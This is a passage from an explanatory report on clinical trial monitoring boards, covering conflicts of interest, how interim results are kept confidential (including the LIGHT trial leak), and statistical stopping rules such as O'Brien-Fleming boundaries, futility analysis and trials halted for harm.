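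Most of the remaining conflicts were research grants, and less than 1% involved personal income such as consulting fees or stock. The CDC figures may be too high, because members sometimes reported ties that the government doesn't count as conflicts. But the rates rely on self-reporting, so they could also miss some conflicts. Still, it seems an agency can run a specialist committee for years with hardly any members who take a vaccine maker's money.

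The best argument for keeping conflicted experts is that a committee can make worse mistakes without them. In a rare disease, the few doctors who have treated enough patients to judge a drug may all have worked on its maker's trials. In 2005, no cardiologist took part in an FDA committee meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict. Cooper and Golec found that average expertise on committees fell sharply after Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with financial conflicts. Congress capped waivers for members with conflicts in 2007 and lifted the cap in 2012.

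Personal income from the sponsor and no other company should probably disqualify a member automatically, given how strongly members who sat on a company's advisory board favoured that company. Research grants and ties to several companies are less clearly harmful, and excluding everyone who has them would sacrifice much more expertise, so case-by-case waivers seem better for those ties than a complete ban.

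The FDA can invite an expert who can't vote because of a conflict of interest to be a guest speaker, without a formal waiver, if the expert discloses their interests at the meeting. A cardiologist with a conflict could have explained the risks of muraglitazar this way. A persuasive speaker could still change members' votes, but the members would know about the conflict and could discount what they heard. The FDA would need to be more open about how it chooses speakers, because it doesn't publish how it decides whether their conflicts are acceptable.

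### Strong opinions and repeat appointments

A reviewer can be biased without a financial stake. A doctor who has spent twenty years arguing for a treatment may find it hard to accept that it kills people. In its draft, the FDA calls this an intellectual conflict of interest and says that people known to have strong views on the treatment are usually unsuitable for a monitoring board. FDA regulations also allow the agency to remove an advisory committee member for bias that interferes with objective advice.

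Rules against strong opinions can exclude good experts, since someone with no opinion about a major treatment may not know much about it. The FDA warns in its draft that too rigid a definition of independence can rule out the most knowledgeable researchers. Such rules are also easy to abuse, particularly on a monitoring board, where the sponsor decides which opinions are too strong. The company testing the heart tablet would quickly notice if a candidate had criticised similar drugs in print, but might regard an equally committed supporter as well informed. To avoid this bias, it could appoint a sceptic and a supporter who had both said in advance what evidence would change their minds.

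The draft's conflict rules also do little about members whom one sponsor appoints repeatedly. Suppose a statistician sits on four of the heart company's boards and earns $15,000 a year from each, for a total of $60,000. The company could stop appointing her at any time, yet she has no financial conflict under the draft, which exempts pay for board work and sets no limit on repeat appointments. If the company paid her the same amount for consulting, the draft would advise against appointing her.

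Sponsors have good reasons to reappoint board members. The draft recommends that boards include members who have served before, and some companies use a single board for all the trials of a drug so that its members can spot a danger that appears in more than one trial. No published figures appear to exist on how common repeat appointments are or how much members earn from them. At the least, each member could tell the rest of the board, and the FDA on request, how much the sponsor had paid them over the past five years. A limit on appointments would protect independence better, but it would exclude some of the most experienced people.

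## Giving a monitoring board secret results without leaking them

A sponsor has to arrange for its monitoring board to see results that the sponsor should not see, and the board has to advise the sponsor without revealing them. In 2015 a drug company published early results it had received in confidence, and a trial of almost 9,000 people ended without an answer to its main question.

### How the results reach the board

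In the heart trial, staff at each hospital record every stroke, heart attack and death and send the records to a central database. A contractor checks the records, and a committee of doctors may decide whether each suspected stroke really was one. None of these people should know which treatment any patient received. An independent statistician, who doesn't work for the sponsor and has no say in how the trial is run, then matches the records to the list showing which treatment each patient received and prepares tables for the board.

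The FDA's draft guidance describes a report in two parts. The open part covers how the trial is running, including recruitment, dropouts and late data, with the treatment groups pooled. The closed part compares outcomes between the groups. Meetings often have the same two parts. The company, the steering committee and FDA staff may attend the open session, where they can answer questions and tell the board about related trials. Only the board's members and the statistician who prepared the tables stay for the closed session.

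At the heart trial's open session, for example, the company might explain that three hospitals are months behind with their records. When the members later compare the number of strokes in the two groups, they will know the count is incomplete.

The draft recommends separate minutes for the open and closed sessions, so that the company can read those of the open one. The board or its statisticians should keep all the records, and the FDA may ask for them after the trial. The agency can then check what the members knew when they advised the company to continue.

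If the board wants no changes, its one-sentence recommendation should be the same whether the results are excellent, worrying or flat.

### Why the sponsor should not see the results

Doctors who hear that the tablet being tested is saving lives may not want their next patient to risk getting the placebo. If they hear that it is failing, they may stop enrolling patients. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline for trials whose design can change partway through, warns that people who know or guess the results may also treat patients, report harms or judge outcomes differently. It cites two surveys in which 76% and 60% of such trials did not disclose how they had guarded against this.

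A company that knows the results could also change the analysis to suit them. If the heart company saw fewer deaths but no fewer heart attacks, it could make death the trial's main measure, and a chance difference might then pass for a planned finding. A company that hasn't seen the results can change its plans without raising this suspicion. Results also affect share prices, so employees who know them could trade on them. The company also has a reason to publish good results early.

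Even pooled results can suggest how well a treatment is working. In a 2018 paper, Fleming and colleagues imagine a cancer trial in which about 15% of untreated patients are expected to survive two years. If the groups are equal in size and 25% of all patients are surviving, one could infer that survival on the new drug is about 35%. That inference could be wrong, because the untreated patients may be doing better than expected, but investors and doctors might still act on it. Fleming and colleagues would give pooled outcomes only to people who need them, for instance to check whether the trial is large enough. By that standard, the heart company should not widely circulate its total of 90 strokes.

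### Whether the board should know which treatment is which

Some boards receive masked tables, which label the groups A and B without identifying which one received the drug. Masking is meant to keep members' hopes for the drug from affecting how they read the results. A cardiologist who expects the drug to work might dismiss 20 strokes in one group against 11 in the other as bad luck if she knew that the 20 were in the group taking it. A masked table would also reveal less if it leaked.

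Most experts still think boards should know which treatment each group received. Eckstein and colleagues describe this position as strong but not universal, and most of the charters they studied gave boards routine access to unblinded data. Fleming and colleagues call masked review misguided because it can delay the recognition of harm. Their example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs for irregular heartbeats. By the time its board learned which group was taking the drugs, 33 patients in that group had died suddenly, compared with 9 on placebo. Deaths from all causes were 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo. The board promptly recommended stopping the trial. Fleming and colleagues claim only that masking may have delayed this recommendation, so we can't infer from the case how many deaths masking caused, if any.

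A board should usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, and it can't apply that rule if it doesn't know which group has the drug. Masking often fails anyway, because side effects reveal who is taking the drug. In the weight-loss trial described below, 333 patients on the drug stopped taking it because of nausea, compared with 21 on placebo. Unmasked boards can also catch mistakes that a masked board would probably miss. In two trials, members saw that the pattern of outcomes made no sense for the drug and realised that the treatment codes in the report were swapped.

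The case for unmasking the board seems much stronger than the case for masking it. A board worried about its own bias could discuss the coded tables at the start of a meeting and then identify the groups before deciding anything. Coded tables need as much secrecy as uncoded ones, since the FDA treats coded comparisons as unblinded data.

### How early results from the LIGHT trial became public

The FDA initially declined to approve naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug later sold as Contrave, because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate. The agency wanted a trial of its effects on the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports on that trial, known as LIGHT. It randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients to the drug or a placebo and counted those who had a heart attack or stroke or died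 of cardiovascular disease.

The trial's main measure was the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly such events occur in the two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 2 means events occur at twice the rate on the drug. The maker, Orexigen, could win approval after about 87 events if the results ruled out a ratio of 2. The trial would then continue in secret to 378 events to test whether the results also ruled out a ratio of 1.4.

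LIGHT had most of the recommended safeguards. Doctors who didn't know which treatment each patient had received judged the events, and an outside firm prepared the board's reports. Orexigen, the board and the steering committee agreed that a small team at the company could see the early results, but only to apply for approval.

In November 2013 the early results showed a hazard ratio of 0.59, meaning a 41% lower rate of events on the drug. When the FDA approved the drug in September 2014, it had already learned that more than 100 people had seen the results, including Orexigen's directors and, according to AJMC's *From Contrave Saga, Renewed Faith in Trials Built on Trust*, its chief executive. The FDA said LIGHT could no longer be used to rule out a hazard ratio of 1.4, though it encouraged the company to finish the trial.

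On 3 March 2015 Orexigen published the early results in a US securities filing about a patent claiming that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk. Its shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). The same day, the board reviewed the results from half the planned events, which were much less favourable.

| Period | Patients with an event, placebo | Patients with an event, drug | Hazard ratio |
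|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| Second quarter alone | 43 | 55 | about 1.29 |
| First half | 102 | 90 | 0.88 |
| All events when the trial ended (64% of plan) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 |

The early result had looked fairly strong. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large only once or twice in a hundred trials. But the result rested on 94 patients who had events, 59 of them on placebo. If 12 of those 59 had been on the drug instead, the groups would have been level. The drug group had 14 fewer cardiovascular deaths, but patients who were no longer taking their tablets accounted for 11 of that difference, which was another warning sign. The bad second quarter could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the drug is harmful.

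In May 2015 the steering committee recommended ending the trial and released the halfway results to correct the public impression. Orexigen and Takeda, which was then responsible for the trial, agreed. Orexigen's shares fell 14%, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015). Patients were already taking the drug, and nobody knew whether it raised their risk by 40%. Nissen and colleagues expected a new trial to take at least three to four years. Orexigen started another, but MedPath's copy of the registry entry, *Naltrexone/Bupropion Cardiovascular Outcomes Study*, lists it as terminated too.

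LIGHT had other problems besides the publication of its results. The FDA had already discounted the trial because so many people had seen the early results. Two years after joining, only 27% of patients on the drug and 17% on placebo were still taking their tablets, which would have made a reassuring result harder to trust. Much of the account comes from people with a stake in it, since Steven Nissen chaired the steering committee and Thomas Fleming chaired the monitoring board. But the FDA made the same complaint about Orexigen before the results became public.

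According to AJMC, Orexigen argued that its duty to investors to secure the patent was more pressing. Fleming and colleagues reply that securities rules did not formally require the release. Orexigen released the results despite having signed a lengthy nondisclosure agreement, so promises alone were evidently not enough. A safer plan would name each person allowed to see the results, exclude anyone with business responsibilities, and set a penalty for any breach.

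### Statisticians, long reports and revealing advice

The statistician knows the results before the board does. If the sponsor employs that person, secrecy depends on someone who works alongside the people running the trial. Ellenberg considered using a separate statistician an important protection, but wrote in 2012 that the practice "remains controversial". One difficulty is that an outsider may not know the trial well enough to notice when a table looks wrong. Seven of the thirteen charters that Eckstein and colleagues studied gave the job to an "independent" or "project" statistician, but another gave it to the trial's lead investigators, who are among the people who aren't supposed to see the results. An outside statistician who joins before the first patient enrols would have time to learn the trial. However, the sponsor would still pay the statistician's firm, which would have a reason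 to please the sponsor if it wanted more work.

A board can also miss a danger because its report is too long. In the LIGHT trial, 1,641 patients stopped their tablets because of side effects. A page on each patient would have made the report more than 1,600 pages long, and under the usual schedule members would have had two weeks to find a difference in deaths that fits on one line. The FDA recommends that boards not routinely review every adverse event individually. Putting deaths, the main outcome and the most serious harms on the first page, and individual cases in an appendix, would help.

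Some advice inevitably reveals something about the results. When the heart trial's board recommends that the company stop enrolling people who have already had a stroke, the company will guess that the tablet causes strokes. The board has to accept this because patients need the protection, and the company can limit the damage by restricting who sees the advice. But a letter advising the company to continue "with close attention to strokes" would reveal nearly as much without changing anything for patients.

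Funders sometimes ask for figures that would also leak interim results. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board*, a review, describes a heart trial whose funder wanted to know its conditional power before paying for an extension. Conditional power is the probability that a trial will reach a statistically significant result if it continues, given the results so far. The board refused because the figure would have unmasked the results. A funder who heard 95% would know that one treatment was well ahead. Funders can reasonably want to avoid spending more on a hopeless trial, but this one could have asked whether patients were joining fast enough for the trial to finish, which the board can answer from pooled data.

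### Sharing results between boards

Two boards monitoring similar drugs may each have half of the evidence for a danger, and neither can see the whole without asking the other. The heart trial's early count was 20 strokes on the tablet and 11 on placebo. If the tablet were harmless, chance would produce a gap that large in about one trial in seven, so the board might well wait. If a trial of a similar drug had the same figures, the combined count would be 40 against 22, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in thirty.

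The FDA's draft says that boards for closely related trials, such as trials of one product in different groups of patients, may consider sharing confidential results when an unexpected safety problem arises. It recommends that charters explain how this sharing would work. The agency can also ask a sponsor to confirm that a board knows about safety data from another of the sponsor's trials, and may meet with the board. Only one of the thirteen charters, from a large British Covid-19 trial, explicitly allowed sharing with similar trials.

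Sharing results between boards is harder when the drugs belong to competitors, because each company would be trusting its secrets to a board that its rival appointed. More people would know the results, and a leak could damage both trials. Boards that shared signs of benefit might also both stop early because of the same chance result, leaving no separate trial to check the finding. Charters should therefore probably let boards share evidence of serious harm, through their independent statisticians, but keep evidence of benefit within each trial.

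## Setting rules in advance for when a trial should stop

After eighteen months, the heart trial's board saw 110 deaths on the tablet and 160 on placebo. If the tablet had no effect on survival, a gap that large would occur by chance in only about one trial in 400. But the board had looked at the results before and would look again, and each look increases the overall probability of seeing such a gap by chance. Most boards therefore agree in advance on a stopping boundary, the level of evidence at which they will consider recommending that the trial stop. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that every trial protocol explain these rules and state who will make the final decision to stop.

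### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large in no more than 5% of trials of a useless treatment. That figure assumes a single test. If a board instead tests at five equally spaced points and stops the trial at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference between equally effective treatments (a false positive) rises to about 14%, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). It rises to 19% with ten tests and 25% with twenty, and with endless testing a false positive becomes certain. An AI developer that kept retesting a model until it passed would run a similar risk.

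Early results also swing widely. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each group, treatment had succeeded for 45 patients in one group and 29 in the other, a difference that would be significant on a single test. With 142 patients in each group, the difference had not been significant. By the end of the trial, the same gap of 16 patients was well within the range of chance.

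Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials from the 1970s and found that 33 had analysed their results before the end. Of the 38 trials with an answer to a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. He illustrated the danger of repeated analysis with a lymphoma trial. At the last of five analyses, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two. This difference would have been significant in a single test but not in one that allowed for five analyses, and Pocock judged the result "interesting but inconclusive".

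### The Pocock, Haybittle-Peto and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

Statisticians express most boundaries as z-scores, which compare a difference with the amount that chance normally produces. For deaths in two groups of equal size, the z-score is roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the total number of deaths. The heart trial's z-score for deaths is 50 divided by the square root of 270, or 3.04. On a single test, anything above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

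Suppose the company planned to continue until 675 patients had died, which would give it about a 90% chance of detecting a drug that cut the death rate by 22%. The board reviews the data after every 135 deaths, so its second review comes at 270 deaths. The table gives the z-score each boundary requires, with the approximate gap in deaths in brackets.

| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
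|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 2.41 (28) | 3.29 (38) | 4.56 (53) |
| 2 | 270 | 2.41 (40) | 3.29 (54) | 3.23 (53) |
| 3 | 405 | 2.41 (49) | 3.29 (66) | 2.63 (53) |
| 4 | 540 | 2.41 (56) | 3.29 (76) | 2.28 (53) |
| 5 | 675 | 2.41 (63) | 1.96 (51) | 2.04 (53) |

The Pocock boundary requires the same z-score at every look. The Haybittle-Peto boundary requires very strong evidence until the last look and then applies the ordinary test. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts even stricter and relaxes steadily, requiring a z-score of 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. In a trial that counts deaths, this amounts to requiring the same gap between the two arms, here 53 deaths, at every look.

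The heart trial's gap was 50 deaths. A board using the Pocock boundary would have considered stopping the trial for benefit, but the gap was three deaths short of the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. The result can also depend on which version of a boundary the board uses. The Haybittle-Peto boundary originally required a z-score of 3 at interim looks, which the trial had narrowly passed, according to course slides from SISCER (2023), a statistics programme at the University of Washington. If the board chose its boundary after seeing the deaths, it could justify either stopping or continuing.

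The Pocock boundary lets a trial stop early when the benefit is large. By Pocock's calculations, a trial with five looks could need about a fifth more patients than a trial with one test, but if the drug works as well as hoped, it ends on average with 31% fewer. He found little advantage in having more than five looks. The drawback is that the threshold at the final look is high, so a trial that finished with a z-score of 2.2 would fail, though it would have succeeded with a single test. SISCER notes that Pocock himself recommends against the procedure.

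O'Brien-Fleming is probably the better default for a long trial. It requires hardly any extra patients, and it is strictest early on, when the results are least reliable and staff may still be learning the protocol. But it can be too strict: at the first look, the heart trial could stop for benefit only if about 94 of the 135 deaths were on placebo and 41 on the tablet. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, suggest capping the required z-score at a value like 3.5, which would reduce the required difference between the two groups from 53 deaths to 41.

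### How alpha spending allows extra meetings

These boundaries assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, but real boards rarely keep to such a schedule. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with placebo in 3,837 heart attack patients. Its board planned seven looks with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. At the sixth look, the z-score for deaths was 2.82, above the required 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the criticism that followed. The board had met by the calendar, so the number of new deaths varied between looks. Critics also asked what boundary would have applied if the board had wanted to meet again a month later.

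Lan and DeMets had by then published an answer. They treat the permitted risk of a false positive, which statisticians call alpha, as a budget that the board spends as the trial proceeds. The sponsor and board agree in advance on a spending function, which sets how much of the budget the board may have used at any point. The function that approximates the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is

α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z<sub>α/2</sub> / √t)

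Here t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far, such as 0.4 after 270 of 675 planned deaths. α is the maximum allowed probability of a false finding of benefit across the whole trial, typically 2.5%, with another 2.5% allowed for a false finding in the opposite direction. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below x. z<sub>α/2</sub> is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α/2, about 2.24 when α is 2.5%.

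With these numbers, the board can spend up to 0.04 of its 2.5 percentage points by the second look, 0.38 by the third and 1.22 by the fourth. At each meeting, the statistician calculates how much new budget has become available since the last one, then sets the z-score boundary so that a useless drug would have exactly that chance of crossing it for the first time at this meeting. For five equally spaced looks, the boundaries are 4.90, 3.35, 2.68, 2.29 and 2.03, close to the original values.

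The calculation depends on when past and present looks happen, but not on when future ones will, so the board can add a meeting whenever it needs one. If members of the heart trial's board were worried about strokes, they could meet again after 338 deaths, half the planned total. They would have about 0.11 percentage points of new budget, and the required z-score for deaths would be about 3. A different function, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), approximates the Pocock boundary and spends 62% of the budget by the halfway point.

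A board could abuse this freedom by meeting more often when the results were close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that this has very little effect on the false-positive rate with the common spending functions, even if the board more than doubles how often it meets. They also cite a worst-case analysis in which someone determined to exploit a spending function could double the false-positive rate. The method still depends on a sound estimate of the total information, since a board can't tell that a trial is 40% complete without knowing how many deaths to expect.

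### Stopping a trial that is unlikely to succeed

A board may also recommend stopping because the trial has little chance of showing a benefit, which statisticians call futility. Suppose the third look at the heart trial had instead shown 200 deaths on the tablet and 205 on placebo. To succeed at the last look, the tablet group would need about 53 fewer deaths than the placebo group. With only 5 fewer so far, the remaining 270 deaths would have to split into about 111 on the tablet and 159 on placebo.

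The probability of success from this point is the trial's conditional power:

CP = Φ((Z√t + θ(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t))

Z is the current z-score (0.25), t is the fraction of information collected (0.6) and c is the z-score required at the end (2.04). θ is the average z-score a full trial would produce, which depends on how well the tablet really works. If it works as well as the company hoped when it designed the trial, θ is 3.24 and the conditional power is 19%. If the small difference seen so far is the true one, the conditional power is 0.3%, and if the tablet does nothing, it is 0.2%.

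Ciolino and colleagues report that trials typically count as futile when this probability falls below a threshold of between 10% and 20%. With a threshold of 10%, the heart trial would continue under the first assumption and stop under either of the others. The charter should therefore specify the assumption as well as the threshold. The fairest assumption seems to be the effect the company originally hoped for, because a company could hardly object to stopping if its drug failed even that test. However, this assumption will keep some hopeless trials going longer.

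The SHINE trial, which tested intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke, had non-binding futility thresholds that were set in advance. The trial stopped after 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients had enrolled, when the results crossed the threshold at the fourth interim analysis. In the final results, 20.5% of patients on intensive treatment had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% on standard treatment. Finishing the trial would almost certainly not have shown that intensive treatment was better.

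*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzed a closer case, a multiple myeloma trial, by applying two spending functions to the same patients' data. At the second look, the trial would have continued under an O'Brien-Fleming design but stopped for futility under a Pocock design. The estimated hazard ratios were almost the same, at 0.87 and 0.88 respectively.

Stopping for futility does not add to the risk of a false positive, but it can end the trial of a drug that works. It also leaves less evidence about side effects and other secondary outcomes. A treatment that helps one group of patients and harms another may look useless on average, so the board has reason to examine important subgroups before stopping the trial. Sponsors also sometimes change their minds. The maker of Aduhelm stopped two trials for futility and later argued that one of them had succeeded.

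### Why harm requires less evidence

The FDA's draft guidance says a board should usually demand less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Doctors may prescribe a useless medicine for years if a board wrongly concludes that it works, so the board needs strong evidence of benefit. If a board suspects that a drug is killing people, it rarely needs a precise estimate of how many. Participants volunteered to help test a treatment, and few would agree to keep taking a drug that appears harmful just to strengthen the proof. Lan and DeMets therefore favour asymmetric boundaries, with a separate rule for harm.

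There are exceptions. If a drug seems to be working, the FDA's draft suggests that it may be worth measuring a possible harm more precisely, so that doctors can weigh it against the benefit. This applies to the heart tablet, which seems to cause strokes but prevent deaths. Stronger evidence can also help if a drug is already widely used, since doctors who trust it may ignore a warning based on weak evidence.

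A low threshold also produces false alarms. If a board compares 20 unrelated side effects at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference, even if the drug is harmless. Members therefore have to ask whether a harm makes biological sense and whether it appears in related measures. Setting a formal boundary for expected harms and using judgement for the rest seems better than applying one threshold to a long list.

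### Three trials that ended because of harm

Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, on the reasonable theory that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the theory. By April 1989 its investigators had assigned 1,455 patients to encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. Of these patients, 33 on the drugs had died suddenly, compared with 9 on placebo.

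DeMets and Lan report that the trial had recorded less than 10% of its expected events. A standard O'Brien-Fleming boundary would have required a z-score above 6 at that stage, which 42 sudden deaths could barely have produced even if all had occurred among patients taking the drugs. The actual z-score was about 3.7. The trial instead used a spending function that was less conservative early on and allowed the board to meet outside the schedule. The board recommended stopping both drugs but let the trial of a third, moricizine, continue. Members had to set aside the theory that had justified the trial, because patients had died even though the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats.

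The Women's Health Initiative tested a combination of oestrogen and progestin in 16,608 postmenopausal women. Its investigators hoped the hormones would prevent heart disease and feared they would cause breast cancer. The trial's monitoring board had a stopping boundary for benefit, a less strict one for harm, and a "global index" that combined the most important outcomes. From 1999 the board saw more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women taking the hormones, but none of these differences crossed its stopping boundary. The board had the investigators inform participants of the risks in 2000 and again in 2001, and the trial continued.

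On 31 May 2002 the board found that breast cancer had crossed its boundary, with a z-score of 3.19 against the required 2.32. This test gave more weight to cancers diagnosed later, because hormones were expected to take years to cause them. The investigators' report in JAMA that July gave these totals, after an average of 5.2 years:

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) |
|---|---|---|
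| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 |
| Death from any cause | 231 | 218 |

The breast cancer results alone might not have justified stopping, since the hormones also seemed to prevent some fractures and colorectal cancers, and the number of deaths was nearly equal in the two groups. But the global index also indicated net harm, and the hormones had failed to prevent heart disease, which was their main purpose. The board recommended stopping this part of the trial about three years early. The extra risk to each woman was small, about 19 more serious events a year for every 10,000 women, but these women were healthy and were taking the hormones to stay that way. Their average age was 63, and doctors have argued ever since about how far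 the results apply to women in their early fifties.

Pfizer tested torcetrapib, a drug for raising HDL (often called good cholesterol), in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease, all of whom also took a statin. The drug raised HDL by about 72%. But by the beginning of December 2006, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking the statin alone. The trial's safety criterion was a p-value below 0.01 for deaths, and the difference met it, with a z-score of about 2.7. An early look for benefit would normally require a much higher z-score. The board recommended stopping, and Pfizer announced the end of the trial on 2 December. The published totals showed the same pattern, with 93 deaths against 59.

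The torcetrapib board had an easier decision than the hormone trial's board. The concern was deaths, the drug was not yet on the market, and patients had shown no benefit that might outweigh the deaths. If the board had waited for a z-score of 3, more patients would have died and doctors would have learned little.

### Why boundaries do not replace judgement

A boundary normally covers one outcome, but a board has to weigh them all. If the heart trial's gap in deaths had been 53 instead of 50, it would have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Board members would still have wanted to know whether the hospitals that were months behind with their records had unreported deaths, and whether the extra strokes were leaving survivors severely disabled. They might also have asked about results from other trials of similar drugs.

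In the propranolol trial, board members discussed at length whether to stop, even after the results crossed the boundary. The drug clearly worked for three years, but stopping would leave doctors unsure whether patients should take it for five years or more. The board decided that the public needed the results, and DeMets and Lan describe the boundary as a useful guide in that decision. Pocock likewise thought stopping rules would make decisions more objective, though they could never be applied rigorously.

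Because a board can set aside its stopping boundary, others can persuade it to do so when it shouldn't. The risk is greater when a board stops a trial for benefit before reaching the boundary, because this raises the chance of a false positive, which the rule was meant to limit. Continuing after crossing a boundary for benefit does not raise that chance, provided that later tests keep their adjusted thresholds. A sensible rule would let boards continue at their discretion but require a written explanation, which the FDA could read after the trial, whenever they stop for benefit before reaching the boundary.

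### Whether early stopping exaggerates benefits

Trials that stop early for benefit may report effects that are too large, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. In a 2010 JAMA paper, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of death by 20%, for example, the stopped trials would typically have shown a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

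The exaggeration was greatest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules did not seem to prevent it. This is a serious problem for patients, since doctors who overestimate a drug's benefits may be too willing to accept its side effects.

Statisticians, including Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming, objected to the study in letters to the journal. A central criticism was that the completed trials are biased too, because trials with lucky early results tend to stop early and so are missing from that group. Suppose 1,000 identical trials test a drug that saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients, and each trial has about a 90% chance of detecting the benefit. Each trial's board checks the results once, halfway through, and uses an O'Brien-Fleming boundary to decide whether to stop. About 300 trials stop, with an average estimate of 30 lives saved per 1,000 patients. The other 700 or so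 continue, and their average estimate is about 18. If reviewers pool all the trials and count each patient equally, they get the correct answer of 20.

Comparing 30 with 18 overstates the error, as the critics say, but a doctor who reads only one of the trials that stopped early will still overestimate the benefit by half on average, even though its board followed the rules. Reviewers should include these trials when they pool results, and doctors should be cautious about any trial that stopped after few events.

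A Brazilian trial of surgery to remove clots after a stroke stopped early for benefit, based on results from 174 of a planned 690 patients. The odds of a better outcome were 2.24 times as high with surgery. When the investigators included all 221 patients enrolled by the time the trial stopped, the figure was 2.28, and Ciolino and colleagues note that it had barely changed. This is weak reassurance, because 174 of the 221 patients were already in the first analysis. A new trial would be a much better check, but once a board has stopped one for benefit, doctors may be unwilling to assign patients to the treatment that did worse.

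## When the sponsor and the monitoring board disagree

The company running the heart trial accepted its board's advice to stop enrolling people who had already had a stroke. If it had refused, the board would have needed help from an organisation with the power to intervene, and those organisations don't normally see the results that worried the board.

### Who can stop a trial

| Body | What it can do | Does it normally see results by treatment group? |
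|---|---|---|
| Monitoring board | Recommend stopping or changing the trial | Yes |
| Sponsor | Stop the whole trial, for any reason | No |
| IRB (ethics committee) | Suspend or end its approval at the sites it oversees | No |
| FDA | Order a halt to all or part of the trial | No, unless the sponsor reports them |

Under US rules, an IRB can suspend a trial that departs from the conditions it set or that has caused unexpected serious harm to participants. The IRB must then give its reasons to the investigator, the institution and the FDA. If each hospital in the heart trial had its own IRB, one IRB could end the trial at its hospital while the other hospitals continued.

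The FDA's order is called a clinical hold. During a hold the sponsor can't give the drug to new participants, and those already taking it are expected to stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds. (An IND is an investigational new drug application, which a company files before testing an unapproved drug on people.) For a large late-stage trial, they include:

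- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- too little information to assess the risks
- unqualified investigators
- misleading information about the drug in the brochure for investigators
- a design that clearly can't meet the trial's objectives.

Ignoring a monitoring board is not on the list, although the danger that the board found might be.

The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, so a hold can take effect very quickly. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor. In older guidance, the FDA reported that most potential holds end at this stage. After imposing a hold, the agency has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. Once the sponsor has answered every point, the agency takes up to 30 days to review the answer, and the trial can't resume until the FDA agrees. Unless the FDA orders a hold,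 its comments on a planned or running trial are "solely advisory", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010).

The FDA issues hundreds of hold letters a year, as Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reports. That total includes letters for trials that have not yet begun.

How long a hold lasts depends partly on how quickly the sponsor supplies the information regulators request. In September 2020 AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed neurological symptoms. Britain and Brazil let their trials resume after about a week, but the American trial stayed on hold for almost seven weeks. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that US officials had asked for details of every neurological event in anyone who had received the vaccine, and were frustrated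 by how long the company took to supply them.

### From recommendation to reply

The FDA suggests in its draft guidance that a board give its recommendation in writing and discuss it with the sponsor. If the sponsor accepts the recommendation, it amends the trial plan. The sponsor normally needs approval from the IRBs, and often the FDA, before the change takes effect, but it can make the change first if participants are in imminent danger.

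The sponsor may instead ask for more analysis. The heart company could reasonably want to know whether the extra strokes came from a few hospitals with unusual patients. But if one recruit in ten has already had a stroke, each month of waiting puts about 11 more of these patients on the tablet. It would be better to suspend enrolment of that group at once and then ask the questions. The board's statistician can answer them without sending the company the tables.

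A sponsor that refuses the board's recommendation without seeing the results is risking patients' lives on a guess. But if it looks at the results first, the FDA may discount the trial, as it did with LIGHT.

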